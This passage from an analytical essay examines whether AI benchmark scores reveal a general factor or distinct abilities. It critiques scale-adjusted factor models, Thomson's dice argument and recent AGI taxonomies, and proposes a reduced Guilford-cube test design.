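Kearns's thesis, posted in February 2026, offers the most explicit attempt to separate scale from abilities. Its structured capabilities model has two steps. A system's size first influences each of five capabilities, and the capabilities then influence the scores:

capability = w × log(size) + r

adjusted score = λ₁ × capability₁ + … + λ₅ × capability₅ + e

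The weight w measures how strongly a capability depends on size, and r is the part of the capability that size doesn't explain, so two systems of the same size can differ in that capability. As in ordinary factor analysis, each λ is a loading and e is the residual for one task.

Before fitting the model, Kearns adjusted the scores for guessing and for levelling off near 100%, with the formula

log((score − c) / (1 − score))

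where c is the score expected from guessing. On questions with five options, c is 0.20, and scores of 60%, 80% and 90% become 0, 1.10 and 1.95. The step from 80% to 90% therefore counts nearly as much as the step from 60% to 80%.

The next table compares the full model with ordinary factor models of the same 4,395 systems and 19 tasks. RMSEA again measures misfit, so lower values are better.

| Statistical model | RMSEA | Share of common variance, two largest factors | R² of those factors with size |
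|---|---|---|---|
| Factor model, raw scores | 0.088 | 72%, 16% | 0.47, 0.42 |
| Factor model, adjusted scores | 0.062 | 41%, 37% | 0.53, 0.37 |
| Structured capabilities model, adjusted scores | 0.068 | 41%, 36% | 0.38, 0.55 |

The table doesn't support Kearns's argument that the dominant factor was a stand-in for size and that including size in the model showed it was illusory. The factor split in two when Kearns adjusted the scores, before size was added. Adding size then changed almost nothing, so the split comes from the adjustment, not from separating size from ability. Both large factors are also still related to size in the last row, as they are meant to be in this model.

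Adding size improved the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria. This shows that size contains useful information about the scores, as expected from the curves that Kearns fitted to each task. But the absolute fit became worse. Chi-square rose from 1,547 to 2,127, and the published figures imply that the degrees of freedom rose from 86 to 100. The extra 14 come from assuming that size affects the 19 tasks only through the five capabilities. If that were true, chi-square should have risen by about 14, but it rose by 580. Some tasks seem to depend on size in ways that the five capabilities don't capture, though the many related systems in the data exaggerate the discrepancy.

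Kearns also tested how well the capabilities predict high scores. For each task, Kearns estimated the capabilities from the other 18 tasks, related them to the lowest 80% of scores on the hidden task, and predicted the highest 20%. The table gives the mean squared error of those predictions.

| Method | Average over 19 tasks | Without Temporal Sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.16 | 0.89 |
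| Principal components, as in observational scaling laws | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Size alone | 3.56 | 2.35 |

The new model had a lower error than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but one task, Temporal Sequences, accounts for 70% of the difference in the averages. Kearns reports that the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), using a test that assumes the two sets of errors are unrelated, although they come from the same tasks. Comparing them task by task gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is still unconvincing. Kearns also calculated the principal components from raw scores but the capabilities from adjusted ones, so the adjustment may explain some of the improvement here too.

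Both methods did much better than size alone. A system's scores on other tasks therefore contain a lot of information that its parameter count doesn't, and size alone can't fully explain the general factor.

### A general factor made from dice

Even if someone measured scale perfectly, removed its effect, and still found a general factor, this would not establish a single underlying ability. Godfrey Thomson, the British psychologist who developed the sampling model, made this point using dice in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (Thomson, 1916).

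Thomson invented ten "tests", each with a score equal to the total of a certain set of dice. There were 145 dice in all. Of these, 109 counted towards one test only and 36 counted towards several, but no die counted towards more than five of the ten tests. Test d, for instance, used 20 dice and test e used 21, and they had five in common. Their expected correlation was

5 / √(20 × 21) = 0.24

Thomson and some students threw all 145 dice 36 times, once for each imaginary schoolboy, and treated the totals as test marks. Spearman's criterion for detecting a general factor was based on whether the columns of the correlation table rose and fell together. A value of 1 was supposed to indicate one, and the dice totals gave 1.04.

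Thomson also worked out the correlations for ten tests that did have a general factor, made up of 19 dice common to all of them. The correlations in the two tables differed by only 0.016 on average, and Thomson calculated that it would take more than a thousand people to begin to tell the tables apart. Even if an AI leaderboard lists a thousand models, they are probably not all unrelated.

Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the overlaps deliberately. Thomson accepted that they were not random but replied that many other arrangements would also pass. He concluded from the dice only that Spearman's calculations couldn't distinguish general ability from overlapping group factors, not that general ability was a fiction.

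Thomson's later version, the sampling model, has many small elements, which he called bonds, and they need no special arrangement. Tredoux (2025) argues in *A Gaggle of g's* that this version presupposes the general factor it was meant to explain away. If every bond can contribute to every test, then each bond is already a small piece of general ability, and the share of bonds that a test uses is the same thing as its loading on the general factor.

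Tredoux is right that the algebra is the same for both theories, but they predict different results when someone changes the system. If there is a single ability, improving it should raise all scores in proportion to their loadings. If there are many bonds, a developer could improve a few and raise only the scores that depend on them. This is hard to test in people, but AI developers can retrain a system on one kind of material and see which scores change. The narrow gains that Spiesberger and colleagues found look more like the effect of many bonds than of a single ability. However, they taught near-copies of test questions, which may not be typical of training.

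Psychologists have revived the sampling model. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes versions from 2009 and 2016, and the 2016 version combines general processes with narrower ones. According to the review, the sampling model implies that correlations between tests would disappear if each test measured only one process. Such tests may be impossible to write, whether for people or for AI systems. If the model is right, the general factor is formative, the term *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* uses for a factor that is a consequence of test performance rather than its cause.

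### Comparing people with AI systems

Reddy argued in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (November 2025) that the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities cannot apply to AI systems at all. Reddy gave AI systems questions on fluid reasoning, crystallised knowledge, quantitative reasoning, and reading and writing. Each answer was scored once for matching the expected answer exactly and once by an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, for being correct in substance. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.175. On crystallised knowledge, every system scored 100% for exact matches but between 25% and 62% from the judge.

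This study gives no evidence about the structure of abilities. Reddy did no factor analysis and tested no people, and the 0.175 comes from comparing two ways of marking the same answers. The list of nine systems includes Gemini 3 Pro Preview twice, so there were only eight, which is far too few to find factors anyway.

The marking itself seems to have gone wrong. As printed, the judge's instructions give 1.0 for both correct and incorrect answers. Reddy's own example of a knowledge question has the answer "Paris" inside a longer sentence, which scores 0 for an exact match, yet every system reportedly scored 100% on exact match for knowledge. The averages agree with the results for the eight systems only if they include a ninth run that got zero from the judge in all four areas. Since the exact-match average for knowledge is still exactly 100%, this run must have scored 100% there too. A run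 with no correct answers can't have matched every expected answer, so the exact-match scores for knowledge are almost certainly an error.

Reddy is right that AI systems tend to write long answers and that exact matching penalises them for it. The failure of Ilić and Gignac's planned model is better evidence against applying the human theory to AI systems, but the model may have failed only because they assigned some benchmarks to the wrong abilities.

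A proper comparison would give people and AI systems the same tasks, mark them the same way, and fit one confirmatory model to both groups. It would then add three restrictions one at a time and check whether each makes the fit worse. The first is that the same tasks load on the same factors in both groups. The second is that the loadings are equal, so that a given increase in an ability raises a score by the same amount in both groups. The third is that people and AI systems with equal abilities have equal expected scores on every task. A researcher can compare the groups' average abilities only if all three hold.

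The third restriction would probably fail. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, which puts people and AI systems on one scale, notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI systems, so one difficulty per benchmark can't fit both groups. The second restriction could still hold, because a visual puzzle might be much harder for AI systems than for people and yet depend on the same ability to the same degree in both groups.

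Researchers have to compare loadings between samples in the original units of the scores. In the first example, one unit of scale adds one point to every score in both samples. But after each benchmark is rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the loading on scale is √(9 / 10) = 0.95 for systems of all sizes and √(0.25 / 1.25) = 0.45 for systems of similar size. An analyst comparing correlations or standardised loadings would therefore report different structures, even though scale affects scores identically in both samples. The same effect could explain why Ilić and Gignac found a higher average correlation for AI systems than for people, even if abilities are organised the same way in both.

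Neither the human sample nor the AI sample should cover too wide a range. A group of people aged from five to fifteen would show a very large general factor, because older children do better at almost everything, and a leaderboard covering six years of AI systems has much the same problem. Researchers comparing the two samples would need to adjust for age in people and for scale and release date in AI systems, and to use few systems from each family. That could leave only a few dozen independent AI systems, enough to detect only large differences in structure.

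## Using a cube to design an AI evaluation

Someone designing an AI evaluation could use Guilford's cube as a plan for covering many kinds of task, without having to believe that each cell is a distinct mental ability. An exam board might similarly plan a history paper with a grid that has periods along one side and skills, such as recalling facts and judging sources, along the other. If every box needs at least one question, the paper can't have ten questions on Tudor dates and none on Victorian sources.

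Such a plan relies only on the weakest of the cube's three claims, that its axes classify tasks usefully. It does not require each cell to be an ability. The difference matters most when reporting scores. A designer who only wants coverage can average over the cells, but publishing a separate score for each cell implies that the cells measure different things.

### Guttman's facet design

The social scientist Louis Guttman developed facet design, a method that uses a grid without treating its cells as abilities. The researcher writes a "mapping sentence" with gaps and lists the options for each gap. A sentence describing a person's performance on an ability test item might have one gap for the item's form (verbal, numerical or figural) and another for what the person must do (infer or apply a rule). Each gap is a facet, and each combination of options defines a kind of test. Verbal analogies,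 for instance, combine verbal form with inferring a rule.

Facet design predicts that tests with more options in common will correlate more strongly. This prediction is about the order of the correlations, so it doesn't require a factor for each combination, and the researcher doesn't have to decide how many factors there are.

Tziner and Rimmer, in *Examination of an Extension of Guttman's Model of Ability Tests*, checked this with three forms of presentation and four operations. The operations were inferring a rule and applying one to abstract concepts, to signs or to concrete items. They gave 17 tests to 335 men who wanted career advice after military service, and 14 tests to 225 men applying for jobs. They then plotted the tests as points on a flat map, using a computer program that tries to satisfy

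d₁₂ < d₃₄ whenever r₁₂ > r₃₄

where d is the distance between two tests and r is their correlation. The misfit was 0.11 for the first group and 0.095 for the second, and by convention anything below 0.15 is good.

On both maps, the three forms of presentation occupied wedges and the operations formed rings. Tests of inferring a rule were in the middle, close to everything else, and tests of applying rules to concrete items were at the edge. This answers Lohman's complaint that the cube treats all cells as equal, because a test's ring shows how closely it is related to the other tests.

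The correlations were much higher in the first group, which Tziner and Rimmer attribute to its greater variety, but the arrangement was the same. That is encouraging for AI evaluation, where the size of the correlations depends so much on which systems are in the sample. But the low misfit shows only that a flat map can represent the correlations, not that the regions match the labels. An analyst has to draw the boundaries, and with 17 points and up to 12 regions, there is a lot of freedom in where to put them. One test, which involves copying patterns with blocks, fell in the wrong ring, and the researchers explained this afterwards by saying that it also required inference. Shuffling the labels and redrawing the boundaries would show how often random labels fit the map equally well.

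The cube can also serve as a facet design. *Guilford's Facet Theory of Intelligence* treated Guilford's scheme as a special case of a general statistical model for tests built from facets. The designer can then keep the three axes and use the data to test whether the cells contribute anything beyond them.

### Eight benchmarks in the cube

The next table puts eight benchmarks and tests from recent AI studies into Guilford's cells. The placements follow the 1966 definitions and the most similar tests on the 1966 list, but someone else could reasonably choose differently.

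| Benchmark | What the AI system does | Closest cell | Other cells involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Answers graduate-level science questions | CMS | CMU, NMI |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answers very hard questions from many fields | CMS | CMU, NMI, NSI |
| AIME 2025 | Solves competition mathematics problems | CMS | NSI |
| Raven's matrices, picture version | Chooses the missing piece of a pattern | CFR | None |
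| ARC-AGI 2 | Works out a visual rule and applies it to a new case | CFR | CFT, NFR |
| τ-Bench | Helps a user while operating software | NMS | CMI, EMI |
| Terminal-Bench | Carries out tasks by typing commands | NSS | CMS, ESS |
| GDPval | Produces work of the kind people are paid for | NMS | CMS, EMS |

The eight benchmarks' closest matches occupy only four of the cube's 120 cells, and counting every cell in the table raises the total to 13. Six of the eight benchmarks have systems as their product. CMS, the cognition of semantic systems, has the most benchmarks because Guilford put arithmetic reasoning there.

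The other 107 cells are empty, including every cell for memory, divergent production, behavioral content or classes. The memory cells are empty partly because of how Guilford defined memory. His 1966 list classifies a general-knowledge test from the Wechsler intelligence scale as cognition (CMU), so questions about known facts don't fill the memory cells. In Guilford's memory tests, people are shown new material that is then taken away, whereas an AI system can usually still access the whole conversation.

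Haznitrama and colleagues ran into this problem when they adapted a test in which people search boxes for hidden tokens and must remember where they have looked. They gave the AI systems a record of all earlier moves, so the systems didn't have to remember them. When they gave the same record to eleven people, the average score rose from 0.900 to 0.981, so much of the difficulty for people had been remembering. A memory test for AI systems would have to remove the material to be remembered, for instance by starting a new session.

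An empty cell isn't always worth filling. The cube shows that no benchmark in the table tests memory for symbolic classes, such as remembering which nonsense words share a spelling feature, but it doesn't show whether anyone needs a system that can do this. Tziner and Rimmer suggest finding out which operations and forms of presentation a job mostly requires, then choosing tests to match. They admit that this may look oversimplified, but it is a better guide than trying to fill every cell.

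Most of the benchmarks also involve several cells. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark with seven categories and eighteen subcategories, handles this by giving each task one primary category and secondary tags for the others. This works well for planning coverage but not for measuring abilities, because a benchmark such as Terminal-Bench still gives a single score for several operations. A designer would need a separate score for each step, much as Guilford took two scores from one list of uses for a brick.

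No AI evaluation seems to have used the cube itself. The closest work is Kramer's (2025) *Cognitive Prompts Using Guilford's Structure of Intellect Model*, which proposes prompts that tell an AI system to choose one operation, one content and one product before it answers. In the paper's one worked example, GPT-4o chose cognition, semantic content and relations for a passage about the world economy. Kramer doesn't compare scores with and without the prompts, and a system that names a cell of the cube isn't necessarily using the corresponding ability.

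### Three taxonomies now in use

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory and makes each worth 10 points out of 100. Kevin McGrew, who helped create that theory, is one of the paper's authors. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

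Factor analyses of people support the ten abilities, but Hendrycks and colleagues did not test whether AI systems' scores divide in the same way. They could not have done so with only two systems, because two points always lie on a straight line. The closest test of the theory on AI systems is still Ilić and Gignac's planned model, which failed, perhaps because they assigned some benchmarks to the wrong factors.

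The equal weights are a separate choice. Fluency, which includes listing ideas and finding several solutions to a practical problem, is worth 6 points out of 100. If every cell of Guilford's cube had equal weight, divergent production would be worth 20. Neither number measures how much fluency matters. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the whole profile because a total can hide a complete failure in one ability.

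In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) drew on psychology and neuroscience to list ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Lead author Ryan Burnell also led the 2023 factor analysis of 29 AI systems, but the new list doesn't come from factors in AI scores. The researchers hypothesize that these faculties cover what a general and capable system needs.

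Burnell and colleagues' list of ten faculties is mostly a claim about coverage. They report no scores, only profiles of imaginary systems, so they have not tested whether correlations between scores support the divisions. They treat problem solving and social cognition as combinations of the other eight faculties, so scores on these two should correlate with the rest by design. Mathematics appears under both reasoning and problem solving, which does no harm in a checklist but is awkward if the two faculties are supposed to be measured separately.

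Burnell and colleagues find few good benchmarks for four abilities on the DeepMind list: metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Guilford's behavioral content covers much of social cognition, but the cube has no category for attention or learning, and its evaluation category covers only part of metacognition. A designer who filled all 120 cells could therefore still overlook attention, learning and the rest of metacognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced Google's public competition to build tests for its framework.

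Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, classify individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. They wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or more, for demands such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. A puzzle about someone's false belief might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. They then used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. A system's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions where no other demand is higher.

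This study has the best evidence that people can apply the categories consistently. Five people rated a sample of questions, and their average agreement was 0.83 on an index where 0.70 is usually considered good. GPT-4o's ratings correlated 0.86 on average with the ratings the five people settled on after discussion. Tests often moved from one cell of Guilford's cube to another, so the cube would need a similar check before anyone used it to plan an evaluation.

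Zhou and colleagues also report mostly low or moderate correlations between their scales, but these are correlations between the *demands* of questions, not the scores of systems. Few questions require both chemistry and history, so the two demands may hardly correlate even if a system that knows more chemistry nearly always knows more history. The study included 15 systems, too few to find out whether 18 abilities are distinct.

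They avoid factor analysis because its results change whenever someone adds new AI systems. Their ability estimates for one system don't depend on any other, which is an advantage when measuring a system. Their scales also predicted success on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks better than the alternatives they tried. But useful predictors needn't be separate abilities. Height and shoe size might both help to predict someone's weight, though they largely reflect the same thing.

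| Taxonomy | Divisions | AI systems scored | Test against correlations between systems' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 10 abilities | 2 | None; the support comes from people |
| Google DeepMind, Burnell and colleagues | 10 faculties | 0 | None |
| Zhou and colleagues | 18 demand scales | 15 | None; they correlated the demands of questions |

### Divergent thinking and vision

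Divergent production is the operation most likely to be missing from current results, so it would be useful to test whether it separates from convergent production across AI systems. The factor analyses of AI scores described earlier don't answer this. The fluency tasks that Hendrycks and colleagues use closely resemble Guilford's, and some have the same names, such as Ideational Fluency and Expressional Fluency. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 4 out of 6 for fluency, while scores rose from 4 to 10 out of 10 for mathematics and from 0 to 7 for reasoning. This pattern would be consistent with fluency being a separate ability, but two systems and such coarse scores can't establish that.

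Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind doubt that anyone can measure creativity objectively in isolation. They place part of it, the ability to come up with many distinct ideas, under cognitive flexibility. Haznitrama and colleagues measured cognitive flexibility with a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning. Every card in that test has a correct answer, so Guilford would not have called it divergent production. Both abilities are grouped under cognitive flexibility, but only data can show whether systems that adapt quickly to a new rule also produce more varied ideas.

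The evidence for a separate visual ability is better but still indirect. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google gave 18 AI systems 544 questions that are easy for people. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. That share depends partly on how many questions were visual, so it doesn't show that there is a visual factor, or even that visual questions were harder. If 400 of the 544 questions were visual and every system missed 5% of the visual questions and 5% of the others, visual questions would still account for 74% of the errors.

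A visual factor, like any other, would have to come from differences between systems. Systems that do well on one visual test would also have to do better on other visual tests than their text scores predict.

Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text. This unequal effect is stronger evidence that the two differ than the share of errors is. Haznitrama and colleagues found something similar in the search for hidden tokens, where GPT-5's score on one image version rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when they added text describing the same situation. A test of the cube on AI systems should therefore vary the content.

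### A grid small enough to test

With three tests for each of its 120 cells, the full cube would need 360 tests. Even the 156 systems in the study by Haznitrama and colleagues would be too few to analyze that many tests. A correlation table from 156 systems has a rank of at most 155, so at least 205 independent combinations of the 360 tests would show no variation. The table would be singular, meaning it has no inverse, so the usual methods for fitting a factor model and calculating chi-square would not work.

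A grid of three operations, three contents and two products has 18 cells and needs 54 tests, three per cell. A sensible choice would be to cross convergent production, divergent production and evaluation with figural, symbolic and semantic content, using classes and relations as the products. This leaves out memory, which is hard to define for AI systems, and cognition, which was hard to distinguish from convergent production in people. Guilford and Hoepfner list tests for 14 of the 18 cells, including all six semantic ones.

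| Operation | Semantic classes | Semantic relations |
|---|---|---|
| Convergent production | Sort 12 words into four classes | Write two opposites of a word, given their first letters |
| Divergent production | Group the same words in many different ways | List synonyms for a word such as "hard" |
| Evaluation | Choose the best of four class names for an object | Choose the best of several close answers to an analogy |

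The old questions would be too easy, and AI systems have probably seen many of them. The designer should write new ones, keep them private, and aim for a difficulty at which current systems get about half the marks. Divergent tests also need a limit on length, because a system could otherwise list synonyms for hours. The rules about tools should be the same for every system, because if one can search the internet during a test, its score partly measures searching.

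The three tests in a cell should not be near-copies, or they will correlate just because they look alike. One solution is to write every cell's tests in the same three styles, so that the effect of a style can't be mistaken for the effect of a cell. Answer format needs similar care. When Haznitrama and colleagues replaced multiple choice with free answers on a text version of Raven's matrices, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 0.540 to 0.605 and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 0.560 to 0.385.

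Each test also needs several runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three identical runs of an easy image version of the hidden-token test, with a standard deviation of 0.38, so a single run would have provided very little information about that system.

Before the designer runs any tests, people who know the definitions should independently assign them to cells, and the designer should drop any test on which they disagree. The designer then publishes the pattern of loadings and does not change it afterward. In the simplest version, all loadings of the same kind are equal. Suppose the general factor accounts for 0.50 of each test's variance, its operation for 0.08, its content for 0.10, its product for 0.02 and an ability specific to its cell for 0.06. The last column of the next table shows the correlations expected in this case, and the other columns show what simpler models would predict.

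| What two tests share | Pairs of tests | General factor only | Additive, with a general factor | The same plus cell abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 324 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Product | 324 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Operation | 162 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Content | 162 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Operation and product | 162 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Content and product | 162 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
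| Operation and content | 81 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| All three (same cell) | 54 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

The last two columns differ only in the bottom row, where the cells add 0.06. A cell model with uncorrelated factors would predict zero in every row except the bottom one. A cell model with correlated factors has 153 adjustable correlations between its 18 factors, so it could reproduce any of the three columns. A good fit alone would therefore not show that the cells are abilities.

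Guilford's later theory also had factors for pairs of categories, such as the evaluation of semantic information. These would raise the correlations in the rows with two shared categories as well as in the bottom row. To allow for them, the analyst can predict the bottom row by adding the three rows with two shared categories, subtracting the three rows with one, and adding the row with none:

0.68 + 0.60 + 0.62 − 0.58 − 0.60 − 0.52 + 0.50 = 0.70

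Any correlation above this must come from something else that tests of the same cell have in common.

This design is sensitive for its size because all 18 cells contribute to one comparison. With the values above, an analysis of variance on 31 unrelated systems would detect the cell abilities about 99% of the time. If these abilities accounted for only 0.02 of the variance, the chance would be about 40%, rising to well over 90% with 156 unrelated systems. The calculation assumes that every test depends equally on the general factor. If some tests depend on it more than others, the differences can look like cell abilities, so the analyst should also fit a model in which the loadings can vary.

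The analyst can use random theories as a baseline, as Horn and Knapp did when they tested Guilford's rotations. The analyst shuffles the 54 tests among the 18 cells a thousand times and fits the same models each time. If the designer revised anything after seeing the scores, the analyst should revise each random theory by the same procedure. A stricter test shuffles only one axis. For products, the analyst randomly splits the six tests that share an operation and a content into two groups of three, and does this for all nine such sets. If the real division into classes and relations fits no better than these random splits, the designer can drop the product axis and halve the number of cells.

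Last, the designer should test the models' predictions on AI systems that were not used to estimate them. These should include whole families of systems, since a close relative of a system in the sample is easy to predict, and the newest systems. The designer estimates the models from the remaining systems' scores on two tests per cell, then uses them to predict each held-out system's score on the third test from its scores on the first two. The baseline is the plain average of a system's other scores, which Zhu's results suggest will be hard to beat. If the cells are abilities, scores on the two tests from the same cell should improve on the additive model's prediction.

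Removing all three tests of a cell would be more useful still. The additive model can predict a system's scores on, say, the divergent production of figural relations from its scores on other tests that involve divergent production, figural content or relations, which a list of unrelated cell abilities can't do. If the additive predictions were accurate, a designer could leave some cells empty and still estimate how a system would do there. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind warn that cognitive tests can't replace trials of a system in the work it will do, so some of the held-out tasks should be real work.
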